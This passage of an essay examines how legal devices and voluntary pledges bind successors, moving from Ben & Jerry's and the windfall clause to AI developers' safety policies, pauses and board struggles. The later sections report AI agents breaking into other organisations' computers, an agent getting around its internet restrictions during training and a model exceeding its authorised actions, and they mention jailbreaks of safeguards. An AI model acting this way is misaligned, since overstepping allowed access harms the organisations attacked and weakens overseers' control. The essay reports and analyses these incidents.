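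| Public benefit corporation | Shareholders with a large enough stake | The board together with a majority of the shares | Shareholders elect the board |
| Purpose trust or foundation as owner | The trustees, by voting the shares, and whoever may sue the trustees | The trustees within the limits of the deed, or a court | Whoever the deed names, often the existing trustees |
| Charitable restriction | The state attorney general | A court, or the attorney general through a settlement | Voters in most states |
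| Contract with an outsider | The outsider | The company and the outsider together | The outsider's own owners or board |

A charter provision protects a promise from a board acting alone, but it does little against a new majority owner, who can elect the directors and then approve the amendment they propose. If changing the provision requires the votes of 80 per cent of the shares, a founder who keeps 21 per cent can block the change. Delaware law stops a bare majority from getting around this by first deleting the 80 per cent requirement. The majority may still be able to merge the company into another whose charter lacks the promise, so the requirement should cover mergers too.

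A special share can give its holder a veto no matter how many ordinary shares a bidder buys. It is less suitable for imposing a financial penalty. Suppose the founder creates a share that the data company must buy back for £12 million if it ever sells its records. Farrell Fritz's *Irredeemable* describes a Delaware decision holding that investors with a right to have their shares bought back are not creditors and can't always force the company to pay, even once payment is due. A company in financial trouble might therefore break its promise without having to buy back the share.

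A public benefit corporation names a public purpose in its charter. OpenAI's main business and Anthropic both take this form. The directors must balance that purpose against the shareholders' financial interests and the interests of other people the company affects. Only shareholders who own at least 2 per cent of the shares, or $2 million worth in a listed company if that is less, can sue to enforce the balance. Courts accept the decision of informed, disinterested directors unless no sensible person would have approved it. A company used to need a two-thirds vote of its shareholders to give up the form, but since 2020 a majority has been enough unless the charter requires more. The form makes it safer for future leaders to keep an expensive promise, because shareholders can't easily challenge them for considering the public, but it does much less to stop them from breaking one.

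In 2022 the Chouinard family gave all the voting shares in Patagonia, their outdoor clothing company, to the Patagonia Purpose Trust. These made up 2 per cent of the total shares. The other 98 per cent went to the Holdfast Collective, a non-profit that spends its dividends on environmental causes. A bidder can't gain control unless the trust sells, and the people who vote the shares don't receive the profits. But a trust with a purpose instead of beneficiaries needs somebody else to hold its trustees to that purpose, and Patagonia announced that the family would choose and oversee the trust's leaders. The arrangement is therefore strong against a takeover but depends on the family's continued commitment. It has had little testing, since it has run for only four years, under people who share the founder's aims.

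A founder can create a charitable restriction by giving a charity an asset for a stated purpose. The attorney general can then sue if the charity uses the asset for something else, even if every trustee agreed to the change. Attorneys general don't depend on the organisation for their jobs, but they have many other cases and may agree to a change on certain terms, as the attorneys general of Delaware and California did with OpenAI's restructuring in 2025. Courts can also alter a purpose that has become impossible or impractical.

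An outsider with a contract can sue without owning shares, but can also agree to release the company in return for money, as the data company's charity was likely to do. American courts generally refuse to enforce a fixed payment for breach that is out of proportion to the harm the parties could have expected. This would be another problem for the charity, which would lose nothing if the company sold its data. The customers' association would lose £15 million, so it could more easily defend a £12 million payment in court.

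### Ben & Jerry's and its two owners

The ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's has tested a combination of these devices since 2000, when it was sold to Unilever, the consumer goods group. Its founders wanted its political campaigning and charitable work to survive the sale. It is a Vermont company, so Delaware's statute doesn't apply.

Ben & Jerry's Foundation's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2026), a brief for the side now suing the owners, describes the terms of the merger agreement with Unilever. The agreement gave an independent board "primary responsibility" for Ben & Jerry's social mission and the integrity of the brand. The board could block the chief executive's decisions on new products, product standards, marketing and trademarks, while Unilever controlled the finances and operations. Independent directors held most of the seats and chose their own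 successors. Unilever could remove an independent director only if a majority of the others asked it to in writing. Unilever's chief counsel at the time, Ronald Soiefer, said "It isn't like Unilever can run out the clock", emphasising that the board was permanent.

The arrangement lasted two decades without a major rupture. According to the brief, the board prevented the closure of a factory in Vermont and resisted cheaper ingredients. Serious trouble began in 2021, when Ben & Jerry's decided to stop selling ice cream in the Israeli-occupied West Bank. Unilever arranged to sell the local rights to an Israeli businessman, and Ben & Jerry's sued (Fortune, 2022). In a December 2022 settlement, Unilever agreed to respect the board's authority. According to the brief, it also promised $5 million to organisations chosen by the board's chair and, under a later amendment, $20 million to a group that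 supports Palestinian farmers. The board's rights therefore gave it some leverage in negotiation, at least while nobody knew what a court would decide.

The board sued again in 2024, accusing Unilever of suppressing its statements about Gaza and Donald Trump and later of forcing out a chief executive who had supported it. Unilever denied censoring the company and said he had resigned. In December 2025 Unilever spun off its ice cream business as the Magnum Ice Cream Company, which became the owner of Ben & Jerry's.

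New by-laws then limited directors to nine years, including years already served. This ended the terms of three directors, including the chair, Anuradha Mittal, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry's Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026). By late January six of the eight directors had left, and the other two had links to the parent company. According to ConfectioneryNews's *Inside Magnum and Ben & Jerry's legal battle* (2026), Magnum argued that it hadn't removed anybody and that the directors had become ineligible, some because of length of service and others because of misconduct or policy breaches.

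The merger agreement, which co-founder Ben Cohen filed with his *Declaration of Ben Cohen* (2022), keeps the by-laws in force only until they are properly "changed or amended". A new by-law could remove all the board's members while leaving the rule against removal in place. Whether the agreement allows this is still in dispute.

In August 2026 a federal judge, Kevin Castel, dismissed seven of the ten claims, and part of an eighth, in Ben & Jerry's lawsuit against Unilever. According to Stempel's Reuters report, *Judge narrows Ben & Jerry's lawsuit accusing Unilever of silencing social activism*, he held that the independent directors and the company's charitable foundation had no right to sue on Ben & Jerry's behalf, even over the appointment and removal of directors. DairyReporter's *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry's claims against Unilever* (2026) quotes him as saying the board's powers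 were "in tension" with the limits on its right to sue. The directors may still challenge the new eligibility rules, and they may sue on their own behalf over payments they say Unilever missed under the settlement.

The agreement has been weak since the original sale because Unilever's subsidiary made its promises to Ben & Jerry's and then bought it. The company with the right to enforce the promises therefore belonged to the company that might break them. Magnum argued that only the chief executive could sue in Ben & Jerry's name, and the independent directors must be consulted about removing the chief executive but have no clear power to prevent it. The founders could have given an outside body its own right to sue over the whole agreement, and enough money to do so. The foundation was a poor substitute because it relied on the company for funding. *Ben & Jerry's Foundation wins court ruling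 in lawsuit against Unilever/Magnum* (McQuiston, 2026) reports that it asked to join the lawsuit only after that funding had stopped.

Another argument for Magnum's side, which doesn't depend on drafting, is that a board that chooses its own successors and that no outsider can dismiss would be hard to correct if it behaved badly. Claims Journal's *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture* (2026) reports Magnum's allegation that Mittal was abusive and discriminatory. She is suing Magnum and Unilever for defamation and says they vilified her for supporting Palestinian rights. The argument applies whoever is right about her.

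### Giving away a windfall in advance

The promises at Ben & Jerry's restricted how later leaders could run the business. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe et al., 2019) proposed a promise about money, in which an AI company would commit in advance to donate a large part of any profits so extreme that it could earn them only through breakthroughs that transformed the economy.

The promise costs little while such profits are remote. Suppose a company thinks it has a one in 1,000 chance of owing $100 billion in 20 years. The expected cost is $100 million, or about $15 million today at a discount rate of 10 per cent a year. A cynical board might pay that for the publicity, but if the profits arrive, its successors will owe the whole $100 billion.

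The company's future leaders would be strongly tempted to get out of the deal. The proposal would therefore make the commitment a binding contract, so that they would owe the money as a debt instead of deciding afresh whether to be charitable. Such a debt is also hard to renegotiate, because the recipients would lose as much as the company gained if it were cancelled. They might still settle for less if they doubted that they would win in court.

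Evasion is probably a greater danger. New leaders could move the profitable business to a sister company that hadn't signed the contract, or spend the money on computers and salaries before it counted as profit. A contract can cover related companies and define profit broadly, but its drafters can't foresee every scheme.

The successors might also claim that their fiduciary duties forbid such a large gift. Delaware's statute gives companies the power to make contracts and to donate for the public welfare, but a particular donation may still be an improper use of that power. If the recipient were a foundation with shares in the company, section 122(18) might overcome the objection that the contract restricts the board. O'Keefe and his co-authors acknowledge that the clause is not a "bullet-proof solution".

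### Could any device make an AI company give up a lead?

Suppose an AI company promises that its models will never be better than second best, and that it will destroy itself if they take the lead. A sceptic could argue that no legal device would hold it to this, because every device depends on people who can change their minds. Directors and shareholders can amend a charter, and a non-profit owner can decline to enforce its rights. If a contract requires the company to delete its model, the government may step in to save it because of its importance to the economy or national security, and creditors will object to losing their collateral. The company could promise its creditors a huge payment if it takes the lead, but the creditors could agree to restructure the debt.

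A more ingenious version gives a prominent critic of AI development 90 per cent of the company's shares, which carry no votes unless the company takes the lead in AI. If it does, he gains control and can shut it down. But doing so would cost him billions, so he has a strong incentive to decide that this particular lead is safe. He could even strike a deal with the board beforehand.

This problem arises partly because the chosen enforcer profits from the breach. Patagonia's founders separated voting rights from profits, and an AI company could likewise give the critic a veto without a large financial stake. He might still change his mind, either for money or because he sincerely came to think the company was safer than its competitors.

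Some of the devices are also stronger than the sceptic suggests. Delaware directors can't amend a charter alone, and the other shareholders can't normally vote away a properly drafted veto share without its holder's consent. One enforcer might give way, but a founder can require several to agree before the company is released. If three enforcers each have a 30 per cent chance of agreeing, and they decide independently, the chance that all three agree is less than 3 per cent. If all three follow the same investor's advice, the chance is 30 per cent.

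Legal commitments are less likely to bind future boards when the gain from breaking them is very large. Unilever and Magnum have spent years in court over the ice cream brand Ben & Jerry's. A company whose lead in AI was worth hundreds of billions of dollars could afford to litigate for longer and offer much more to anyone with a veto. It could also lobby for a change in the law, which Delaware's legislature made within a few months of the *Moelis* decision.

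If the company sold its chips and cancelled its data centre, it would be restrained without anyone having to enforce the commitment, as it would be if it sold the chemical plant. The next chief executive could order replacements, but they would take time to arrive, and in a close race the company could lose its lead through that delay alone.

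## What AI developers promised and what happened to the promises

Frontier developers have made most of their safety promises in policies that they can rewrite themselves. No charter provision protects these promises, and no outsider holds a veto over changes to them. If they bind a company's leaders at all, it is because breaking them would embarrass the leaders, upset their staff or drive away customers. The time to keep several of them has now arrived, or come close enough for the people who made them to change their minds.

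### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic (2023) published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) on 19 September 2023. It described AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. The more dangerous a model's capabilities, the stricter the safeguards Anthropic would need against misuse of the model and theft of its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Anthropic promised that if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities, it would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models", where scaling means making models more capable.

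The company stated in a footnote that it could not call a dangerous model acceptable merely because competitors' models were just as dangerous. It would loosen the rules substantially only in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and it would consult governments first. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause, which was sensible because a company with money in reserve has less to gain by carrying on.

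In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement supporting British government proposals, Anthropic called its promise to pause "perhaps the most notable aspect" of its policy. But nobody outside the company could enforce the promise. The board could amend the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which chooses some of Anthropic's directors.

The second version, in October 2024, had a much wider escape clause, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research organisation GovAI. Under the wording in use by May 2025, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another developer had reached, or was about to reach, a dangerous capability without equivalent protection. Anthropic reasoned that its own models would then add little to the danger, which is close to the excuse it had ruled out in 2023. In return, it promised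 to acknowledge the overall risk, including the risk from its own models, and to press the American government for regulation.

Anthropic also loosened some smaller promises. It had promised to test its models every three months, and after finishing one round three days late it extended the interval to six months. In March 2025 it dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level before building models that needed the level below. In May 2025, the month it first activated its ASL-3 safeguards, it decided that they need not protect the weights from sophisticated insiders. The company gave technical reasons for each change, such as that the three-month interval had led to hurried testing, and these may well have been good reasons. But each old rule had become awkward to keep, or was about to become so.

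### What version 3.0 changed

Anthropic replaced the policy on 24 February 2026. The table compares the main terms.

| | September 2023 | October 2024 to February 2026 | Since February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| When Anthropic promises to pause or delay | Whenever its safeguards fall behind its models | The same | When it clearly leads with a "highly capable" model, or when every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards and Anthropic's are weaker |
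| What happens if competitors are careless | The promise stands, except in an extreme emergency | Anthropic may lower its safeguards | Anthropic makes no promise to pause |
| Who can change the policy | The board, after consulting the trust | The same | The same |

A "highly capable" model is roughly one that could replace Anthropic's entire research staff at a competitive cost or dramatically speed up progress in AI.

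Anthropic's new policy no longer contains a general promise not to train or release dangerous models without adequate safeguards. The company also moved its most demanding security standard, meant to stop governments from stealing model weights, to a list of recommendations for the whole industry. It promised to maintain its existing ASL-3 safeguards whatever its competitors do. It kept an officer responsible for the policy, a channel for anonymous complaints, and a roughly annual check by outsiders that it follows its own procedures.

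Anthropic's revised policy added two kinds of document. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals on which the company will publicly grade itself, though the company does not treat them as firm commitments. Risk Reports, due every three to six months, assess the danger from its models, including some that it uses only internally. If Anthropic goes ahead with a dangerous model largely because competitors' models are dangerous too, the board and the trust must both approve the report. The policy requires outside review only if the trust asks for it, or if a report both covers a highly capable model and leaves out important information.

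Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic's default has changed. Anthropic used to promise strong future safeguards that it might lower if competitors were careless. It now promises weaker ones that it will strengthen if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead. A chief executive who wants to carry on therefore no longer has to invoke an exception and explain herself, as she would have under the old policy.

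The remaining promise to delay applies mainly when the company would lose little by delaying. A company with a long lead has less to gain by rushing, so even a small loss from breaking the promise might be enough to make it comply. But Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) ends the duty once the company no longer believes it has a significant lead. A long delay would give competitors time to catch up, which would tend to release Anthropic from its promise.

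By October 2026 the latest version was 3.4, which took effect on 8 July and was the fourth revision in under five months. Changes in April gave the trust the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers, and made clear that Anthropic could pause even when the policy did not require it. In July the company stopped promising to show complete Risk Reports to all staff with ordinary clearance and instead promised to show them to at least 200 employees, saying that some of the information was too sensitive to share so widely as the company grew. This may be prudent, but employees who have seen the evidence are among the few people able to object if a future leader ignores it.

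### What the old policy achieved

*Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026) gives the most detailed account of how the policy worked. Holden Karnofsky led the rewrite and works at Anthropic, so he is defending his own project. He also helped invent this kind of policy in 2023, with the AI evaluation group METR, and he admits to several mistakes in it.

Karnofsky credits the old policy with making Anthropic's models harder to "jailbreak", or trick into ignoring their safeguards, when people ask for help with chemical or biological weapons. The policy created pressure for classifiers, which are separate AI systems that screen requests and answers, so researchers gave them priority. Many departments then had to cooperate. Engineers had to build the classifiers into the product and keep them cheap to run, while other staff dealt with customers whose harmless requests had been blocked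 and decided who should be exempt. Karnofsky thinks this effort would probably have failed if the company hadn't publicly declared the goal, but he is less sure that the goal deserved so much effort.

The company also published a report on its safeguards. Karnofsky says that when employees proposed weakening a safeguard, colleagues often remarked that the company would have to explain the change in its next update. Having to explain a broken promise is a small deterrent, but employees faced it every time they considered a change.

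He considers the results for security mixed. The policy led Anthropic to expand its security work and to limit how quickly data could leave its systems, which makes large files such as model weights harder to steal. But he worries that this drew attention away from more ordinary protections. Employees also disagreed about whether the standard required protection against theft by technical staff with authorised access to the weights, which he considers unrealistic to achieve in the time available.

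Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, disputed in a comment on Karnofsky's post that efforts to prevent jailbreaks had succeeded. He believed that someone could still get past the safeguards of essentially any model with about ten hours' work, and that this was a trivial delay for anyone serious about building a biological weapon. He added that he had spent only about five hours thinking about the question and might be wrong.

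Anthropic (2026) says in its assessment that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its own, and that some companies built similar classifiers. If they copied Anthropic, the pledge had effects well beyond the company, but if they had their own reasons to act, Anthropic might have built its classifiers anyway. Nobody can observe what Anthropic would have done without the pledge, and most of the evidence comes from its employees.

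### Where it reportedly failed

Under Anthropic's old policy, if the company had concluded that a model could help a state develop biological weapons, or could dramatically accelerate AI research, it would have needed safeguards that Karnofsky thinks no company could build in time. It would then have had to stop or drastically slow its work. He says he felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities", though he doesn't think the company made unreasonable judgements.

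A larger penalty makes it more expensive to break a promise openly, but it also gives people more reason to deny that the promise applies. Suppose evaluators think there is an even chance that a model has crossed a threshold. If crossing it means spending $20 million on safeguards, their managers can easily afford to be cautious. If it means a pause that would cost $5 billion, the managers have a strong reason to ask for another test or a different reading of the threshold.

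On 10 February 2026, two weeks before it released version 3.0, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully replace an entry-level researcher at the company. If the model had crossed that threshold, Anthropic would have had to make a detailed case that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. The company said that ruling out that ability was becoming harder and depended on more subjective assessments than it would like. It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway, as it had promised to do when it launched an earlier model.

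The tests were also less decisive than Anthropic had expected when it wrote the policy. It activated its ASL-3 safeguards in 2025 because it could no longer show convincingly that the risk from biological weapons was low. More than nine months later, after a large randomised trial, Karnofsky said that the company still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Anthropic had originally assumed that crossing a threshold would alarm governments enough to make them act, but a company that paused on such unclear evidence might have persuaded nobody.

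Some of the highest standards could not be met in any case. The research institute RAND had described the security needed to resist the most capable governments as "currently not possible". Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that their models would reach the relevant capabilities within two years. Karnofsky had long doubted that a company could protect its weights from states on a short schedule, but he supported asking for such protection because he hoped that regulation would arrive or companies would "figure something out".

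### The dispute over changing it

Karnofsky argues that a pledge can be useful even if it can be broken. A public goal that is difficult but achievable still gives employees a reason to cooperate, because failure would embarrass the company and annoy its leaders. He compares the old policy to a runner trying to break the world record in a five-kilometre race, who would probably run faster if he aimed for his personal best.

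Karnofsky also thinks a pause by Anthropic alone would usually be a mistake. Some competitors would treat it as an opportunity, and politicians might think the company was raising a false alarm. A leading developer is in a better position to propose that everyone slow down, just as a chess player who is ahead is more credible when offering a draw. He accepts that pausing alone might sometimes be right, but doubts anyone could specify those circumstances in advance.

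Anthropic could have kept the old promise and later used its escape clause. Karnofsky thought this would teach other developers that they could abandon a promise as soon as it became inconvenient, without causing alarm. Williams and Freund add that relying on the clause would have given the company a reason to claim that its contribution to the danger was small, even if it wasn't.

Karnofsky's most general argument is that a rigid promise distorts planning and risk assessment when a company's leaders care about safety, and that leaders who don't care will probably abandon the promise as soon as it has a real effect. This leaves out leaders who care somewhat but are under pressure from investors and competitors. The embarrassment of breaking a promise could be enough to make them keep it. His own account of the classifiers seems to describe people like this, who might have neglected the work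 without a public promise.

Karnofsky openly rejects the aim of writing a policy that would improve a company's conduct even if nobody there valued safety. Version 3.0 therefore protects poorly against a hostile successor, who could publish perfunctory reports and unambitious goals without breaking it. Karnofsky hopes outsiders would notice by comparing the company's reports with those of other companies.

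Habryka thinks the change broke a promise that people had been told they could rely on. He says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the RSP bound the company and that he should hold it to the thresholds. He had been complaining that Anthropic had broken an earlier, vaguer promise not to advance the state of AI. The employees disputed this and pointed to the RSP as an example of an explicit commitment.

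Habryka pointed to an online exchange in which Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, rebuked a sceptic for saying that the policy did not make clear when the company would pause. Hubinger has since said he meant that the policy stated its conditions clearly, not that Anthropic would never change them. The original policy did provide for amendments, as Karnofsky emphasises, but he also accepts that Anthropic was responsible for giving people the impression that it had bound itself.

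Habryka did not think Anthropic should have kept the old policy. He had told its employees years earlier that no company could meet the security standard, and says they dismissed his doubts. But even a good reason for changing a promise does not compensate the people who relied on it. Someone who took a job at Anthropic or stopped criticising it because of the pledge has already given the company what it wanted. Their main remedy is to trust its next promise less. If they can't recover what they gave, the company has less to lose by changing the policy.

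Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to view it more favourably. They already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company won't keep. But they still think dropping the promise makes Anthropic more likely to release an unacceptably dangerous model. Releasing one in defiance of a pledge would have caused a scandal, whereas admitting the danger in a Risk Report would attract less attention. They also worry that other developers will copy the weaker promises without copying the reports.

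They suggest promises that Anthropic could have made whatever its competitors did, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before it releases especially capable models. An outsider could check the staffing promise from a headcount, and neither promise would require the company to stop while others continued. They also argue that a company which blames the lack of collective action should campaign harder for regulation.

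Dario Amodei was Anthropic's chief executive in both 2023 and 2026, so the pledge failed to bind the people who made it. The leadership was mostly the same, but it faced stronger competition and had less hope of government help. The pledge did delay the change somewhat, since Karnofsky began pushing for it in February 2025 and needed a year to complete it. But the board that could have insisted on the promise agreed to rewrite it, and the outsiders who had relied on it had no vote.

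### OpenAI's two pledges

OpenAI made a more dramatic promise in its charter of April 2018, a statement of principles rather than a legal charter. It feared a race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI promised that if another project that shared its values and cared about safety came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It suggested that this might apply once the other project had a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

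OpenAI has not publicly invoked the clause. It is hard to say whether the company has broken it, because OpenAI can decide for itself whether a competitor shares its values and is close enough to succeeding. Invoking the clause would also mean telling investors who expected OpenAI to win that a competitor was ahead. A promise like this is very tempting to break, and outsiders can't verify when it applies. Most of the board has changed since OpenAI published the charter, but Sam Altman was a member then and became chief executive in 2019, so one of the pledge's original sponsors would have to decide whether to honour it.

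OpenAI made the second pledge in July 2023, when it announced a "superalignment" team to work on controlling AI systems much more intelligent than people. It promised the team 20 per cent of the computing power the company had secured by then, to be used over four years. Jeremy Kahn reported for *Fortune*, in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous kind of AI* (2024), that the team never received anything close to that amount. According to his sources, the company repeatedly turned down the team's requests for more.

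OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned. Leike said publicly that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. But OpenAI hadn't said how much the team would receive each year, so in principle it could still have supplied the promised amount by July 2027. This made the pledge difficult to enforce in its first year, because nobody could prove that the company had missed a deadline.

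Altman was in charge when OpenAI made this pledge and when it disbanded the team, although the board had dismissed him for a few days in November 2023. But the two people who had announced the pledge and wanted the computers left. They had done the most inside the company to enforce it, and after they left, a colleague who wanted the same chips for a product faced less opposition.

### Google and weapons

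In June 2018 Google promised not to design AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms. Thousands of its employees had protested against Project Maven, a contract to help the American military analyse drone footage, and some had resigned. Google let the contract lapse. That October it also withdrew from the competition for a Pentagon cloud computing contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure that the work would fit its new principles. For a time the pledge seems to have influenced decisions with a lot of money at stake.

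Google removed the list of forbidden uses from its AI principles in February 2025. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior executive at Google, explained the change by saying that democracies should lead in AI at a time of global competition. In the new principles, Google still promised to respect international law and human rights, but it no longer ruled out weapons.

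Sundar Pichai, who had announced the original pledge as Google's chief executive, still held the job, but his circumstances had changed. Military work had become more valuable, and the employees who had once made it difficult for Google seemed to have less power. In April 2024 Google had dismissed about 50 people after protests against a contract with the Israeli government. These changes fit fairly well with the idea that leaders keep a promise while they have more to lose by breaking it than by keeping it. It is harder to show that Google changed the pledge because employees had less power, since its own explanation concerned international competition.

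### Scoring the White House promises

Individual cases can mislead, because broken promises attract more attention than kept ones. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined the 16 companies that accepted eight voluntary commitments arranged by the Biden administration between July 2023 and July 2024. The commitments covered matters such as testing models before release, protecting model weights and helping people to recognise AI-generated content. The paper broke them down into a detailed scoring scheme and graded each company on what it had publicly disclosed.

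OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and the average was a little over 50 per cent. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 per cent and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

A score of zero doesn't prove that a company left its models unprotected, because the scores depend on what it had told the public, and companies have reasons to keep security measures secret. A high score may partly reflect how much a company publishes. The study also can't establish how much the promises changed companies' behaviour, since they might have done many of the same things anyway. It does show that outsiders often lacked the information to tell whether a company had kept its word, in which case breaking it would do the company little harm.

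Most of the largest signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Meta, had the same chief executives in 2025 as when they signed. Two smaller signatories, Inflection and Stability AI, had changed theirs. The scores therefore mostly reflect how leaders treated their own promises, and are little evidence of how new leaders treat promises made by their predecessors.

### The pauses of 2026

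In the summer of 2026, the leading developers did slow some of their work. In July, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI responded by pausing for two weeks some of its latest models' reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI says it also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August.

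At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations' systems during badly configured tests. It then halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, as it explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). This was less than the general pause described in the old RSP, but it came within months of Anthropic dropping that promise, so a company can evidently pause without having promised to.

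OpenAI went further in September. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that an agent in training got around restrictions on its internet access on 20 September. OpenAI stopped that training run, then announced that it would pause all other training, testing and use involving tools for its most capable models. It said it would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. A few days later, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) that the company had abandoned the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after the model did not reliably keep to what it was authorised to do in internal tests.

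These steps are better evidence about present leaders than a published policy is, because a developer that delays can fall behind in a close race. But a leader who cared only about profit might have done much the same. Customers would not want a model that exceeds its instructions and breaks into other people's computers, and a developer that sold one could face lawsuits and investigations. The pauses are the strongest evidence of a leader's concern for safety where they lasted longer than these commercial and legal risks would justify, but outsiders don't know enough to say how long a pause the risks justified.

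OpenAI's own framework may also have had some influence. It requires safeguards during development, as well as before release, for models at its highest level of danger. In August the company had said it could not rule out that Astra, the model it was then preparing to release, had reached that level for hacking. But OpenAI was also responding to an attack, so the effect of the written promise is hard to separate from the effect of the attack.

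Altman and Amodei still lead their companies, so no successor has had to decide whether to follow their example. The lost weeks of training cannot be recovered, so they would not affect a successor's decision. A new chief executive at OpenAI could resume the training as soon as she decided the safeguards were good enough, and could release GPT-6.1 Astra if the company still had it. Competitors would give her a reason to hurry. Google announced its new model, Gemini 4 Argon, on 30 September, two days after the news that OpenAI had shelved its own.

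The pauses could still constrain her somewhat. If OpenAI has built better controls in the meantime, it will be easier for her to keep using them than it was for Altman to introduce them. Employees and journalists will also compare her response to the next incident with his. The shelved model may constrain her most, because OpenAI now has test results showing why it held the model back. If she released it unchanged and it caused serious damage, the victims' lawyers could ask her in court why she had ignored those results.

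## Non-profits, trusts and boards at AI developers

A new chief executive at OpenAI who wanted to release the shelved model might be overruled. OpenAI's non-profit parent has a safety committee that can halt a release, and the non-profit's board can replace the company's directors. At Anthropic, an outside trust elects most of the board. Whether such bodies can restrain a chief executive depends on who may overrule her, who appoints and removes those people, and who can change the arrangement. These powers provide little restraint if she chooses the board members who could dismiss her, or if the people subject to a veto can vote to abolish it.

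The table shows how five arrangements had fared by November 2026.

| Arrangement | Formal power | Tested? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's non-profit board before 2025 | Dismiss the chief executive | Yes, in November 2023 | It dismissed Sam Altman, who returned within five days |
| OpenAI's safety committee | Delay or halt a release | To some extent | It formally requested two delays and met no resistance, according to its chair |
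| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elect and remove four of seven directors | Not in any public dispute | It has filled seats but never publicly opposed the chief executive |
| DeepMind's proposed independence from Google | Legal separation from its owner | Never took effect | Google ended the talks in 2021 |
| xAI's public benefit status | None over Elon Musk, though directors had to consider the public | No | The company had dropped it by May 2024 |

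### OpenAI's original structure

Altman, Musk and others founded OpenAI as a non-profit in 2015. It set up a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to raise money, but the non-profit's board stayed in control. The board chose its own members and could dismiss the chief executive and amend its own rules. Investors had no vote, and OpenAI advised them to view their investment as something like a donation.

OpenAI also capped investors' returns. The earliest investors could receive at most 100 times their investment, and anything above that would go to the non-profit. The cap resembled the windfall clause, except that investors had accepted it before investing. It also reduced one source of pressure on the board, since an investor who had reached the cap would gain nothing from a further risky release.

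### Five days in November 2023

On 17 November 2023, four of the six members of OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. The four were Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and three outside directors, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. They said that Altman had not been consistently candid with them, but gave no examples.

Microsoft had promised OpenAI about $13 billion and had no seat on the board. It offered jobs to Altman and any employees who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees, including Sutskever, who had changed his mind, signed a letter threatening to leave. Many employees had been about to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion, and Altman's dismissal put that sale in doubt. Altman was chief executive again within five days. Of the four directors who had voted against him, only D'Angelo kept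 his seat.

Invented numbers can illustrate why the directors gave way. Suppose they thought removing Altman would leave the mission 10 points better off if the staff stayed, but 20 points worse off if most of them left, because the same work would continue at Microsoft, where the non-profit had no say. Insisting on the dismissal would then make sense only if the staff were at least two-thirds likely to stay. That was no longer plausible once nine in ten had signed the letter.

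One reading of these events is that the structure failed. It was meant to let directors with no financial interest overrule a chief executive whom investors supported, but the first time they tried, investors and employees reversed the decision in less than a week. This may also have permanently weakened the board's power to dismiss a chief executive, because a future director who expects to lose her seat and change nothing has little reason to vote for a dismissal.

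The other reading is that the board had the legal power to dismiss Altman but lacked the preparation and support to make the dismissal last. No court overturned it, and Altman returned because the directors agreed to reinstate him. They had not prepared a public explanation, won over senior staff or warned Microsoft in good time, and they went through two interim chief executives in three days. They still obtained some concessions. Altman stayed off the board until March 2024, while a law firm investigated. According to OpenAI, the firm found that the directors had acted within their discretion but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal.

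Better preparation would probably have helped. Employees who knew the board's reasons might have hesitated to sign, and a respected successor would have given them somebody to stay for. But an explanation would not have changed the value of their shares or Microsoft's ability to hire them. Former board members had a chance to explain the decision at length when they testified in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI (SAN, *Elon Musk loses lawsuit against OpenAI*), but by then Altman had been back in charge for more than two years.

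### The bargain with two attorneys general

OpenAI later proposed to end the non-profit's control of the business. According to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*, OpenAI argued that it had to restructure to raise the capital its goals required. Investors had pressed for this. The Japanese company SoftBank, for example, could have reduced a planned investment if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of 2025.

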